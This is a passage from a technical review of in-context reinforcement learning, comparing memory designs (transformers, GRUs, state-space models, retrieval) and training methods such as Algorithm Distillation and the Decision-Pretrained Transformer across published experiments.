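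To compare the agent with people, the team designed 30 test tasks by hand. In Two Doors, for example, the goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the player has time to reach only one per episode. One hundred people first practised on 23 other tasks. Each then attempted every test task once, with a lifetime of one, two, three, five or eight episodes, which gave about 19 attempts for each combination of task and lifetime.

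The median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with more episodes, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. This supports the view that AdA adapts at a similar pace to people, but it is weak evidence of which plays better. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, while AdA saw a much coarser image than they did. AdA had also trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second.

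AdA couldn't solve some tasks that people could. In one of them, Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together by pushing them with a third, because lifting or touching either one destroys it. Such situations are extremely rare in AdA's training tasks. AdA's ability to work out new combinations of familiar objects and rules carried over best.

### What memory, size and variety contribute

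The Adaptive Agents Team compared three kinds of memory in networks with 76 million weights each. Transformer-XL did best, and a plain GRU, as in RL², failed to adapt. A GRU that could also attend to 64 stored activations recovered most of the difference between the two. It stored only every eighth activation, so it could attend to the last 512 steps, less than two of the longest episodes. Attention therefore helped even without a record of the whole lifetime.

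The comparison used one random seed for each network. The team justified this with five runs of AdA at this size, in which the median score had a standard deviation of at most 0.04. But those runs don't show how much a GRU's results vary, and Duan and colleagues had found large differences between RL² runs. The comparison is therefore good evidence that this GRU did badly with this training method, but weaker evidence about recurrent memory in general.

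Longer memory also improved AdA's scores. The team increased the number of cached steps from 100 to 700, which in a six-layer network extends the theoretical reach from 600 to 4,200 steps. Scores over five episodes kept rising even after this reach exceeded 1,500 steps, the maximum length of five episodes. Since the theoretical reach already covered all five episodes, the further gain probably came from reading more of that history directly instead of relaying it between layers.

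Larger networks also did better after the same number of training steps, particularly on hard tasks and with many episodes, but they took more computation to run. When the team held total computation constant, a transformer with about 57 million weights did best, and larger ones did worse. Longer memory was still worth the extra computation.

To test the effect of task variety, the team compared agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks with agents trained on a pool of 25 billion. The smaller pool combined 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games (sets of goals and rules), and the larger one 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks. The difference was greater for a 75-million-weight transformer than for a 23-million-weight one, which suggests that larger networks are more likely to overfit a small pool.

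Neither agent could have trained on every task in even the smaller pool. Each trained for 25 billion steps, and a task that passed the filter ran for 30 lifetimes of at least 75 steps, so an agent could train on at most about 11 million different tasks. The larger pool therefore probably helped because its landscapes and games were more varied, rather than because it had more combinations. Another of the team's experiments supports this. When all tasks took place in a single empty room, transformers with more than 42 million weights did worse than smaller ones, even though there were at least as many tasks as in the varied landscapes. But the agents trained in the empty room had different teachers from those trained in the varied landscapes, which may explain part of this result.

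### Longer lifetimes and demonstrations

An AdA agent trained on up to six episodes per lifetime stops improving after about 13 episodes. To find out why, the Adaptive Agents Team separately raised the training maximum to 24 episodes and made the memory reach four times as far by storing only every fourth step. A GRU summarised recent events before each stored step so that the agent wouldn't miss what happened during the skipped steps.

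Training on longer lifetimes helped even without longer memory, probably because the agent learned better ways to explore and refine a solution. Longer memory alone didn't help, because an agent trained on lifetimes of at most six episodes hasn't learned to use information from the twentieth. Combining the two worked best, and the agent kept improving over lifetimes of more than 30 minutes, so it was using experience from many episodes and not just copying its most recent one.

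AdA can also learn from a demonstration. In one test, an expert agent controlled AdA's body for the first episode while AdA received the observations as usual, and then AdA took over. On the 30 hand-made tasks, AdA's median score was higher with the demonstration than without it for every number of episodes tested, although it had never trained on demonstrations. It still scored lower than the expert.

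Demonstrations worked best for short routes and for solutions with one or two rules. After longer demonstrations, AdA tended to remember only some of the rules and went back to exploring. Recordings of human experts also helped on some tasks, but AdA still didn't solve Spacer Tool.

### The price of generality

AdA's tasks share physics, objects and types of rule. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) wanted tasks with less in common. Their generator, AnyMDP, produces small abstract worlds with up to 128 states and five actions, and randomises both the rewards and the effects of every action. It also makes the most valuable states exponentially harder to reach by acting at random, so the agent has to explore systematically.

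Because the worlds are small, software can calculate the best action in every state. The network, OmniRL, was trained on recordings of good and bad behaviour to predict the best action at each step. To vary the number of tasks, Wang, Shao and colleagues made four training sets of 128,000 recordings each, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 worlds with 16 states. The table shows how much the network's prediction error fell as its context grew, and how many steps of context it needed to cut the error by 80%.

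| Training worlds | Error reduction, training worlds | Steps to 80% | Error reduction, new worlds | Steps to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 81% | 880 | 18% | Not reached |
| 1,000 | Over 65% | Not reached | 38% | Not reached |
| 10,000 | At least 87% | 2,400 | 84% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | At least 85% | 5,200 | At least 85% | 5,100 |

A network trained on 100 worlds adapted quickly to those worlds but learned little in new ones. A network trained on 128,000 did equally well in both, but in worlds from its training set it needed about six times as many steps as the network trained on 100. With 10,000 training worlds or fewer, too much training made the network worse in new worlds while it continued to improve in familiar ones. Wang, Shao and colleagues therefore stopped training early in the two smallest cases, so the figures for those training worlds are lower limits.

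The corridor shows why a more general agent takes longer to find familiar goals. An agent that has only seen goals in cells 2 and 6 finds them in 4 steps on average in its first episode. An agent prepared for all six cells searches the left side first. It takes 2 steps to reach cell 2 and 8 to reach cell 6, an average of 5, but it can also find a goal in cell 7.

An agent that knows the possible worlds needs more observations to identify the one it is in as the number of candidates grows. If each observation rules out at most half of the remaining candidates, identifying one of 100 worlds takes at least 7 observations, and identifying one of 128,000 takes at least 17. An agent with no list of candidates has to learn how its world works. In a world with 16 states and five actions, it has 80 state-action combinations to try, many of them more than once because their results are partly random.

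The experiment may exaggerate how much training on more worlds slows the network down. The network trained on 128,000 worlds was still improving when training ended, so it might have become faster with more training. It had also seen only one recording of each world, while the network trained on 100 worlds had seen 1,280 of each. Going from 10,000 to 128,000 worlds added 1,200 steps and barely improved the result in new worlds, so more tasks from the same generator seem to bring little benefit once the network has stopped relying on memorised answers.

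The trade-off is compatible with AdA's results for two reasons. First, AdA kept its first-episode score when it trained on longer lifetimes, whereas Wang, Shao and colleagues varied the number of tasks. Second, AdA was tested on new tasks, and in their experiment the extra time was a disadvantage mainly on familiar ones. A network that recognises familiar tasks quickly has no advantage on a new task it can't solve.

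More variety doesn't always make a network worse on its training tasks either. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compared two kinds of supervised learner as the number of tasks increased and the total amount of data stayed constant. Both improved on new tasks. The kernel learner, which uses fixed input features, lost accuracy on its training tasks. For the learner that could develop its own features, the main effect was better generalisation.

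Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that short tests underrate general learners and that researchers should measure performance at the end of a long context. This is reasonable when an agent has time to learn. But a walking robot falls over if it adapts too slowly, and Hoppmann and Scholz note that a self-driving car needs to adapt extremely fast and perform well from the start. A specialised learner may be better for a narrow set of tasks.

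### How far the ability carries

A larger version of OmniRL, trained on worlds with 16 to 128 states, also worked in environments that its generator had not produced. The table below compares it with the same kind of network trained on Garnet, an older generator of random worlds, and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns each task from scratch. A score of 0% corresponds to random actions and 100% to the best possible policy. The numbers in brackets are how many steps each learner needed to get close to its own best score.

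| Environment | OmniRL trained on AnyMDP | OmniRL trained on Garnet | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AnyMDP worlds, 16 states | 95.3% (2,000) | 47.8% (1,600) | 92.0% (297,000) |
| New Garnet worlds, 64 states | 80.4% (8,000) | 87.3% (7,400) | 98.7% (614,000) |
| Dark Room, 10×10 | 91.7% (2,800) | 75.6% (20,800) | 89% (31,100) |
| Frozen Lake, slippery | 79.5% (7,700) | 31.3% (11,800) | 96% (208,000) |
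| Pendulum, normal gravity | 73.4% (33,000) | 0% | 90.2% (2,000,000) |

OmniRL learned far faster than Q-learning, but Q-learning often ended with a better policy. The kind of variety in the training tasks mattered as well as the amount. Random actions reach most states fairly easily in Garnet's worlds, so a network trained there has less need to learn systematic exploration, and it did worse almost everywhere else. OmniRL also needed some help to transfer, so Wang, Shao and colleagues divided the pendulum's continuous positions into 60 states and adjusted the rewards in some environments.

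Theory also suggests that training on varied tasks can help a network handle new ones. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows mathematically, in a simplified supervised setting, that a network can learn to handle tasks that had zero probability in training. Diversity can also speed up training, because the network first learns what the tasks have in common and then quickly learns how they differ. This speedup applies to weight updates during training, so the network may still adapt more slowly at deployment.

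Evidence for transfer to new kinds of robot task is more limited. *METTA* reports that its lead over other methods was especially large on families of Meta-World tasks held out of training. But a large lead over methods that do badly doesn't by itself mean the new method solves these tasks reliably.

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how task variety affects agents whose weights keep changing, in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. Their agents combined objects according to unknown recipes in a grid world and trained on ten sets of tasks, one after another. Each set contained between 1 and 256 maps and an equal number of recipe structures. Agents trained on more varied sets lost less performance when a new set began.

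But too much variety slowed further progress. With 16 maps and 16 structures, the success rate at the end of each set rose from about 69% in the first to 94% in the tenth. With 256 of each, it was 81% at the end of the tenth. These agents' success on the first set rose from 77% to 93%, although they were no longer training on it. Seth and colleagues think the updates kept improving the skills that all the tasks shared while weakening those specific to the current set. Larger networks, Transformer-XL memory and three methods designed for continual learning didn't remove the plateau.

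## Where recurrent and other compact memories hold their own

Recurrent networks did badly in the AdA, LocoFormer and ReLIC experiments, but in some other experiments a recurrent network beat a transformer by a wide margin. In others, a change to the training method mattered as much as the type of memory.

### Lists that grow until the agent fails

Most memory tests have a fixed length, so two agents that both pass look equally good. For *Memory Gym*, Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023) built three games that get harder until the agent fails, like the party game in which players recite an ever-longer list. They compared a GRU with Transformer-XL on these games.

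In Endless Mortar Mayhem, each round shows the agent one new command, to move to a neighbouring tile or stay put, and the agent has to carry out all the commands so far in order. The first mistake ends the episode. In Endless Mystery Path, the agent follows an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it steps off. In Endless Searing Spotlights, it collects coins in the dark while avoiding moving lights, so it has to keep track of its own position. The table shows averages over five training runs.

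| Game | GRU | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Mortar Mayhem, commands carried out | 115 (best point in training) | 17 |
| Endless Mystery Path, tiles reached | 26 | 20 |
| Endless Searing Spotlights, coins collected | 23.9 | 6.7 |

The command counts seem to include repeats, given the length of the episodes. Reaching a list of 14 commands takes 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 executions, so the GRU could handle lists of about 14 commands and Transformer-XL lists of about five.

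Transformer-XL failed even when the records it needed were well within its memory. It could read 256 earlier steps directly. With the game's default timings, an agent working through a list of six commands had last carried out each of the first five about 124 steps earlier, so the cache still held those records. Adding layers, widening the network and lengthening the cache did not close the gap.

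Part of the problem was a weak training signal. When Pleines and colleagues also trained Transformer-XL to predict the next correct tile, using answers supplied by the game, its score rose to as much as 36. The network could therefore store more than it had learned to from reward alone. Adding a higher learning rate late in training and information about the current time raised the score to 47, still less than half the GRU's.

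Another possible cause is that training treated the cached activations as fixed, whereas the GRU's gradients could run back through up to 512 steps, which would have made it easier for the GRU to learn what to store. Pleines and colleagues suggest that cached activations computed with earlier weights may also have hurt performance. They tested neither explanation.

In the original, fixed-length games, Transformer-XL completed 99% of the tasks on average when it also learned to reconstruct its input images, but 56% when it didn't. The GRU completed 82–83% either way. Pleines and colleagues did most of their tuning on these shorter games, which may have put Transformer-XL at a disadvantage in the endless ones. In all these games, the memory covers only one episode, so the results don't directly measure learning across attempts.

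### A recurrent network that generates the policy's weights

A recurrent agent can also perform poorly because of how its policy uses the memory. In a plain RL² network, the policy's only input is the hidden state, so that state has to encode both what the agent has learned about the task and what it is observing now.

Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, separated these two jobs with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. A GRU reads the history τ, and a final layer turns its hidden state into the weights φ of a small policy network. That network then receives the current state s:

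$$\phi = f_\theta(\tau), \qquad a \sim \pi_\phi(a \mid s).$$

At deployment θ stays fixed and only φ changes with the history, so this is still in-context learning. At the start of training, the final layer produces the same φ for every history, and Beck and colleagues found this initialization crucial.

The recurrent hypernetwork earned more reward in all three grid worlds than methods that learn to identify the task explicitly, including a version of VariBAD with its own hypernetwork. It also led by a wide margin in two of four simulated walking tasks, in both of which the agent wasn't told which direction was rewarded. It was narrowly ahead in the third and slightly behind in the fourth, where 65 physical parameters varied. In a Minecraft task, it learned to remember a coloured signal through 16 rooms more reliably than the VariBAD version.

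Giving the current state to the policy a second time, without a hypernetwork, also improved on plain RL² and matched the hypernetwork in two walking tasks. Some apparent failures of recurrent memory may therefore come from how the memory is connected to the policy. The study included no transformers, so it doesn't show which kind of memory is better.

### Remembering a cue and crediting an action

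Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end, 1,000 steps away. If the agent sees the sign on its first step, it only has to remember the direction. If the sign is behind the agent, it must first step back to read it. That step brings no reward until the end of the corridor, so during training the agent must also learn that an action 1,000 steps earlier made the reward possible. This problem is called credit assignment.

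Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, gave each problem a length. A task's memory length is the number of recent observations needed to predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history would. The credit assignment length after a history h is

$$c(h) = \min\{\,n : G_n(h, a^*) > G_n(h, a') \ \text{for every worse action } a'\,\},$$

where G_n is the expected reward over the next n steps and a* is the best action. It measures how long the agent must wait before the best action starts to pay off.

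The corridor has a passive version, where the agent starts at the sign, and an active version, where it starts one step away. Small penalties for falling behind schedule teach the agent to walk to the far end, so it hardly needs to explore. The memory length equals the length of the episode in both versions, but the credit assignment length is 1 in the passive version and the whole episode in the active one.

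A transformer solved the passive version at every length up to 1,500 steps. An LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, doing worse than an agent without memory that guesses at the junction. In the active version, both networks failed at 250 steps, although the transformer did better at around 100. The transformer could remember a sign for 250 steps and could reach the junction, so its failure came from credit assignment. Adding layers helped at lengths up to about 100 but not at longer ones.

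The LSTM had the advantage when the agent needed only a short memory. Ni and colleagues hid either the positions or the velocities of simulated robots from the agent, which could work them out from a few recent steps. In most of these tasks, the LSTM learned from less experience than the transformer.

Exploring in one episode to get more reward in the next is also a long-term credit assignment problem. Full attention gives an agent access to what it found earlier, but the agent still has to learn to explore.

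### Training transformers on stored experience

AMAGO, from Grigsby and colleagues, is an off-policy transformer agent, meaning that it learns from stored experience. Such agents usually have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward, each with its own sequence network. Running several transformers over long sequences for every update takes a lot of compute, and earlier attempts to share one transformer between the actor and critic had been unstable.

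AMAGO uses one transformer for both the actor and the critic and updates everything together. The actor learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. Grigsby and colleagues prevent this objective from changing the critic, because otherwise the critic's values could rise without the actions getting any better.

Attention was a second source of instability. An agent that needs one particular step from a long history learns to focus on it sharply. Such sharp focus requires very large attention scores, which can disrupt training. AMAGO controls these scores with extra normalisation and rescaled weight matrices.

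The third change is to the discount factor. AMAGO normally acts with a value of 0.999 or more instead of the common 0.99, so rewards 1,000 steps away still count. Such high values usually make training less stable, so AMAGO learns with many discount factors in parallel, at least some of which are likely to provide a strong training signal.

Stored experience also helps when rewards are rare. If the agent doesn't complete its instructions, AMAGO can train on the episode as if those instructions had included the goals the agent did reach. In a 30×30 maze, the agent needed this technique to learn.

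AMAGO solved the passive corridor at 10,000 steps, the longest that fit in GPU memory. Grigsby and colleagues also tested it on POPGym, a collection of small memory tests. On nine that rely heavily on recall, AMAGO scored 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an earlier GRU agent scored 0.19. Because that agent used a different training algorithm, they also replaced AMAGO's transformer with a GRU on some of these tests, and the GRU did worse. A version without AMAGO's other changes collapsed on 9 of 39 tests, while the full version was stable in more than 120 runs.

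In Meta-World's ML1 tasks, where a short history is enough to reveal the goal, success on held-out goals fell slightly as the context grew.

Training on very different tasks caused another problem. If the critic predicts reward as a number, tasks with large rewards produce large errors and dominate the updates. Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, turned the prediction into a choice among bins, which makes the size of an update depend much less on the size of the rewards. The actor imitates a stored action only if the critic rates it above the current policy's average:

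$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,Q(h,a) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,Q(h,a')\,\right]\,\log \pi(a \mid h).$$

Here Q is the critic's rating. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds, no matter how much better the action is, and 0 otherwise.

To test the diagnosis, Grigsby and colleagues trained agents on five video games after multiplying the rewards of one by 100 and dividing those of another by 10. Agents trained with the old objectives learned the game with the enlarged rewards but made no progress on the other four. Those trained with the new objectives were much less affected. On the 45 training tasks of ML45, AMAGO-2's success rate was more than double that of RL² after 100 million steps. The same transformer with the old objectives did worse than AMAGO-2, so memory can't explain the whole lead over RL².

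AMAGO-2 also learned from its own attempts in some settings. In 16 video games with unseen levels, it did better on its second attempt, especially where it could see only part of the screen. In BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, it improved on only a few tasks.

### State-space models: fixed size, parallel training

A state-space model keeps a state of fixed size, as a recurrent network does, but updates it with a linear formula:

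$$x_n = A\,x_{n-1} + B\,u_n, \qquad y_n = C\,x_n + D\,u_n.$$

Here u is the input, x the state and y the output, and A, B, C and D are learned matrices. A GRU applies a nonlinear function at each step, so it can't process step 500 until it has finished step 499. Linear steps can be merged in advance. Two of them give

$$x_2 = A^2 x_0 + (A B\,u_1 + B\,u_2),$$

which is again a matrix times the old state plus a vector. A computer can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. With enough processors, 1,000 steps take about ten rounds. At deployment, the model makes one cheap update per step.

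Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023) adapted one such model, S5, in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They added a flag to each step that makes the merging discard everything before a boundary. This keeps lifetimes separate within a training segment, as masks do in a transformer.

Lu and colleagues trained agents over lifetimes of 16 episodes to balance a pole on a cart without seeing any velocities. Random matrices, fixed for each lifetime, scrambled the observations and actions, so the agent had to learn the controls by trying them. S5 outperformed a GRU and ran twice as fast. It also continued to do well over 32 episodes, while the GRU appeared to have overfitted to the training length.

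S5 also earned more reward than an LSTM when the lifetimes came from six different simulated control tasks. It transferred to some held-out tasks but failed to swing up a pendulum, where the observations, actions and rewards were all unfamiliar. Because transformers were slow on long sequences, Lu and colleagues ran them only on a simple recall test, where S5 and the transformer both achieved perfect median scores.

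In newer state-space models such as Mamba, the update also depends on the input, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, trained Mamba and a transformer of similar size to imitate recordings of other agents learning. They tested both on new versions of four simulated robot tasks with hidden goals, directions or speeds. With each network at its best context length, Mamba scored higher on all four tasks, though only narrowly on two. They also found Mamba easier to tune, which may explain some of its lead.

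### Summaries and exact look-ups

A fixed-size memory works well when the task requires only a summary of the agent's history. In the bandits from the RL² experiments, the order of the pulls doesn't matter, so the agent needs only the number of wins and losses for each arm. For 50 arms, that is 100 numbers, however long the agent plays. In ReLIC's houses, by contrast, the agent may need to recall one particular view among thousands.

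Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) analyse this difference mathematically in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*. Their networks predict each noisy output in a sequence by learning a hidden linear rule that connects inputs to outputs. Arda and colleagues measure regret over the whole sequence.

When each output comes with its input, the network only has to keep a running estimate of the rule linking them. A one-layer state-space model does this as well as any method that weights observations only by their age. One-layer linear attention has higher regret because the best it can do is weight everything in a fixed window about equally. When the input comes a known number of steps before its output, state-space models need less memory than attention to achieve the same rate of regret.

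The advantage reverses when the network has to find the right input by its content, where the state-space models in the analysis need exponentially greater width than softmax attention. Experiments with standard transformers and Mamba-2 followed the same pattern. The proofs cover what each network can represent, not what it would learn from reward.

### Selecting experience for the context

Retrieval systems store records outside the network and copy only some of them into the context. Shi and colleagues' module for recognising familiar places works this way. Simple systems choose the most recent records or those most similar to the current situation, but a similar record may have no effect on the agent's decision.

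Li, Zhang and Chandra (2026), in *Downstream-Aware Context Selection for Online In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate how much removing records would change what a language-model agent does. For a driving task, they define the effect of keeping only a subset S of the history H as

$$y(S) = \log\!\left(1 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid q, H)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid q, S)\right)\right),$$

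where q is the current situation and D_KL measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities. Checking every subset would take too many calls to the language model, so five small networks learn to predict y. Their combined rankings determine which records to delete first, and a further rule decides how many to keep at each decision.

In simulated traffic, this used 23–26% fewer tokens than the full history, with similar driving performance. In ScienceWorld, a text environment with science tasks, Li and colleagues instead trained the predictors on the loss in final score. The agent used 52.1% fewer tokens than with the full history and scored 96.06, compared with 95.50. It also used 37.8% fewer tokens than an agent that selected records by similarity.

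In the driving task, the method treats the decision based on the full history as correct, so it learns to reproduce that decision rather than improve on it. It also permanently drops the oldest record whenever its window is full. Li and colleagues therefore show how to use a limited history with less computation, but not how to search a very long one.

### Why the studies disagree

The training algorithm can affect which memory does best, as results on the POPGym benchmark show. A GRU did best in the benchmark's original tests, which used PPO, the on-policy method from the ReLIC experiments. AMAGO's transformer, trained off-policy, later beat the GRU on the same tests.

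Tuning and implementation also matter, so a poor result for one state-space model is weak evidence about the others. In POPGym's hardest test of repeating earlier observations, an older state-space model scored −0.49, while S5 scored 0.91. Lu and colleagues, who tested S5, had changed the model, used a different version of PPO, and matched S5 to the GRU by number of weights instead of state size.

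A comparison can also be unfair if one model's memory extends further back than the other's. This may have been the case when ReLIC was compared with Transformer-XL, but it doesn't explain Transformer-XL's low score in Endless Mortar Mayhem.

The task also matters. Attention has an advantage when a test depends on one distant cue, while a compact state suits tasks that depend on a few recent observations or a running estimate. The following table compares the designs at deployment, assuming that attention layers store the keys and values of past steps.

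| Design | Computation per action | What it stores | Reach | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Constant | A fixed-size hidden state | No fixed limit, but old information can fade | Trains step by step; the LSTM in Ni and colleagues' passive corridor began to fail at 250 steps |
| State-space model | Constant | A fixed-size state in each layer | No fixed limit, but old information can fade | Finding a record by its content can require a very large state |
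| Transformer-XL | Constant once the cache is full | Recent activations in each layer | The cache directly, and about one more segment per layer indirectly | Relayed information fades; learned poorly in the endless games of Pleines and colleagues |
| Full attention | Grows with every step | Keys and values for every step | The whole lifetime, until memory runs out | Can get worse beyond its training length; may need more experience to learn short-memory tasks |
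| Attention to summaries (Gupta and colleagues) | Grows, but more slowly | 32 summary entries for every 256 steps | The whole lifetime in compressed form | Loses details that the summaries omit |
| Retrieval | Depends on the search and the number of records selected | Records outside the network | Any record still in storage | Can leave out the record that matters |

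## Learning from recorded histories instead of live trial and error

Most of the agents described so far learned from reward while acting in their training environments. Supervised learning on stored data instead gives the network a target at every step. This stronger signal let Duan and colleagues' recurrent network match the Gittins index on bandits.

Two methods train agents on stored data, and the resulting agents still learn by trial and error at deployment. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to imitate the recorded behavior of other agents as they learned. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action in a task from a record of earlier interactions with that task. Beaussant and Mounsif's Mamba agents used Algorithm Distillation, and OmniRL used a method related to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

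### Imitating an agent while it learns

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Pick a task and train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on it from scratch, updating its weights until it solves the task. Save every observation, action and reward from the whole run. This record is a learning history.
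2. Repeat this for many tasks. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 histories in each of their small grid worlds and 4,000 in a 3D water maze with a hidden platform.
3. Cut random stretches out of the histories, each several episodes long, and train a transformer to predict every action from what came before it in the stretch.
4. Freeze the transformer and put it in a new task with an empty context. It picks actions, and their outcomes fill the context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

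The third step trains the transformer to predict all the source agent's actions, the clumsy ones from early in a run as well as the skilled ones from the end, without labeling which ones were good. But the source agent improves during its run, so the actions that follow a stretch of episodes are on average slightly better than the actions in it. A transformer that predicts these later actions accurately therefore acts slightly better than the policy in its context. At deployment, these better actions enter the context, and the transformer improves on them in turn.

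### Why one episode of context is too short

Suppose the recordings come from agents learning to find goals in all six possible cells of the corridor. A network that can read only the current episode starts each one with an empty context, so it has no information about where the goal is or whether the source agent was in its tenth episode or its thousandth. Its best prediction at that point is the average over all the recordings, about half left and half right. The network therefore learns a fixed skill, with the same prediction at the start of every episode.

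If the context also holds three earlier episodes, which took 12, 10 and 8 steps and gave a reward in cell 6, the next recorded action is probably a step to the right. To predict it, the network has to use the earlier reward and estimate how much the source agent had learned.

Laskin and colleagues tested this by training transformers with different context lengths on one of their grid worlds. The transformers needed two to four episodes of context to learn a near-optimal procedure. The first signs of improvement appeared when the context was about as long as one episode. This is consistent with the argument, because at the start of a new episode, a context of that length still holds most of the previous episode.

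A long context isn't enough if the recordings show no learning. Laskin and colleagues trained a second transformer with the same context length, but only on recordings of agents that were already experts. In most environments its performance stayed flat or got worse. Experts never search, so this transformer had no examples of how to find an unknown goal. They also filled both transformers' contexts with recordings of policies that ranged from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-trained transformer roughly matched the performance of the policy it was given, while the one trained on learning histories improved every policy until it was close to optimal.

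The number of training tasks also affected how well transformers learned new ones. A 9×9 room with an invisible key and an invisible door allows 6,561 possible tasks. Transformers trained on 18 or fewer tasks did not improve at all on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best. An LSTM trained on the same kind of data also learned in context, though less well than the transformer.

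### Predicting the best action from any record

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Each training example consists of a set of past transitions from one task, a query state from the same task, and the best action in that state. A transition is a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The transitions can come from random behaviour, so DPT doesn't need recordings of another agent learning. During training, the network predicts the best action after reading one transition, then two, and so on, which prepares it to act on either a little evidence or a lot.

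At deployment the agent starts with an empty set, treats its current state as the query, and draws an action from the predicted probabilities. After each episode it adds that episode's data to the set. The training objective doesn't include exploration, but the agent explores because it can't yet predict the best action with confidence. In the corridor, three of the six possible goals lie to the left of cell 4, so an agent with no evidence goes left half the time. Once its record shows that cells 1 to 3 are empty, "right" is the only action that can be correct.

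Drawing a new action at every step can make the search erratic. If the agent goes left to cell 3 and finds nothing, two possible goals remain to the left and three to the right. The network doesn't take the current episode as input, so the agent turns back with a probability of 60%. Lee and colleagues describe a variant that also takes in the states and actions of the current episode and treats those actions as correct. After going left once, the agent would keep going left. They prove that under idealised conditions this variant amounts to posterior sampling, a general form of Thompson sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines this interpretation empirically.

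Lee and colleagues used the simpler version in their experiments. On five-armed bandits, it matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 pulls. In Dark Room, they trained it on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. When given recordings of random behaviour with an average return of 1.1, it achieved 61.5. If the recordings included a step onto the goal, the agent walked straight there. Algorithm Distillation did worse with the same random recordings because it learns to act somewhat better than the behaviour in its context, rather than to jump to the best policy.

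### What data each objective needs

Both methods minimise the same kind of loss, the negative log-probability of a target action:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(\theta) &= -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(a^{(n)}_t \,\middle|\, h^{(n)}_{t-1},\, o^{(n)}_t\right),\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPT}}(\theta) &= -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(a^{\star} \,\middle|\, s_{\text{query}},\, D_j\right)\right].
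\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line, n indexes the learning histories, and h is the history up to the previous step. In the second line, D_j is the first j transitions of the record, and a* is the best action in the query state. The target is the action the learning agent took in the first loss and a* in the second.

| | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Context in training | Several consecutive episodes of a learning run | Any transitions from the task |
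| Target | The next recorded action | The best action in the query state |
| Order of the episodes | Essential, because it shows the improvement | Not needed |
| Main cost | A complete learning run for every training task | Someone or something that knows the best action in every training task |

Algorithm Distillation requires a lot of interaction data. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues ran an agent for 2,000 episodes of 50 steps on each of 2,048 tasks, or about 205 million steps. Logs from a controller that has already finished learning can't replace these learning histories, as the results from the expert-only transformer showed.

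DPT's requirement is easy to meet in a bandit, where the experimenter sets the payouts and knows the best arm. In harder tasks, somebody has to solve each training task first. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 goals, then used its final policy for the labels and its stored experience for the contexts. The resulting DPT agent did about as well as one trained with optimal labels, so the labels can come from another learning algorithm if that algorithm solves the task.

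The source of the contexts matters less, unless it is an expert. Lee and colleagues show that, in theory, DPT learns the same policy from any contexts that cover the same possibilities, as long as whoever collected them knew nothing about the task beyond what is in the record. Expert recordings break this condition because an expert's choices reveal the answer. When Lee and colleagues mixed such recordings into the bandit contexts, the network became less likely to choose arms that the experts had rarely pulled.

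### When the recorded actions are poor

Many organisations have logs of mediocre behaviour and no expert to correct them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* (2026), by Berkes, Taboga and colleagues, presents a method for this case called SPICE. It makes decisions using estimates of each action's value, meaning the reward that would follow from it, rather than using the imitated actions. A transformer with several output heads produces these estimates. The average of the heads' estimates serves as a first guess μ, and the spread of their estimates shows how uncertain that guess is.

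At deployment, SPICE updates the guess with a fixed formula. If the first guess counts as much as N real observations, and the agent has since tried the action n times with an average result of ȳ, the new estimate and its variance are

$$m = \frac{N\mu + n\bar{y}}{N + n}, \qquad v = \frac{\sigma^2}{N + n},$$

where σ² is the assumed noise in a single result. Suppose poor training data led to a guess of 0.2 with the weight of two observations, and eight trials then average 0.8. The estimate rises to (0.4 + 6.4) / 10 = 0.68. As in UCB1, uncertain actions get a bonus: the agent picks the one with the highest value of m + β√v. In tasks with many states, SPICE also counts results from similar states, weighted by how similar the network's internal features are.

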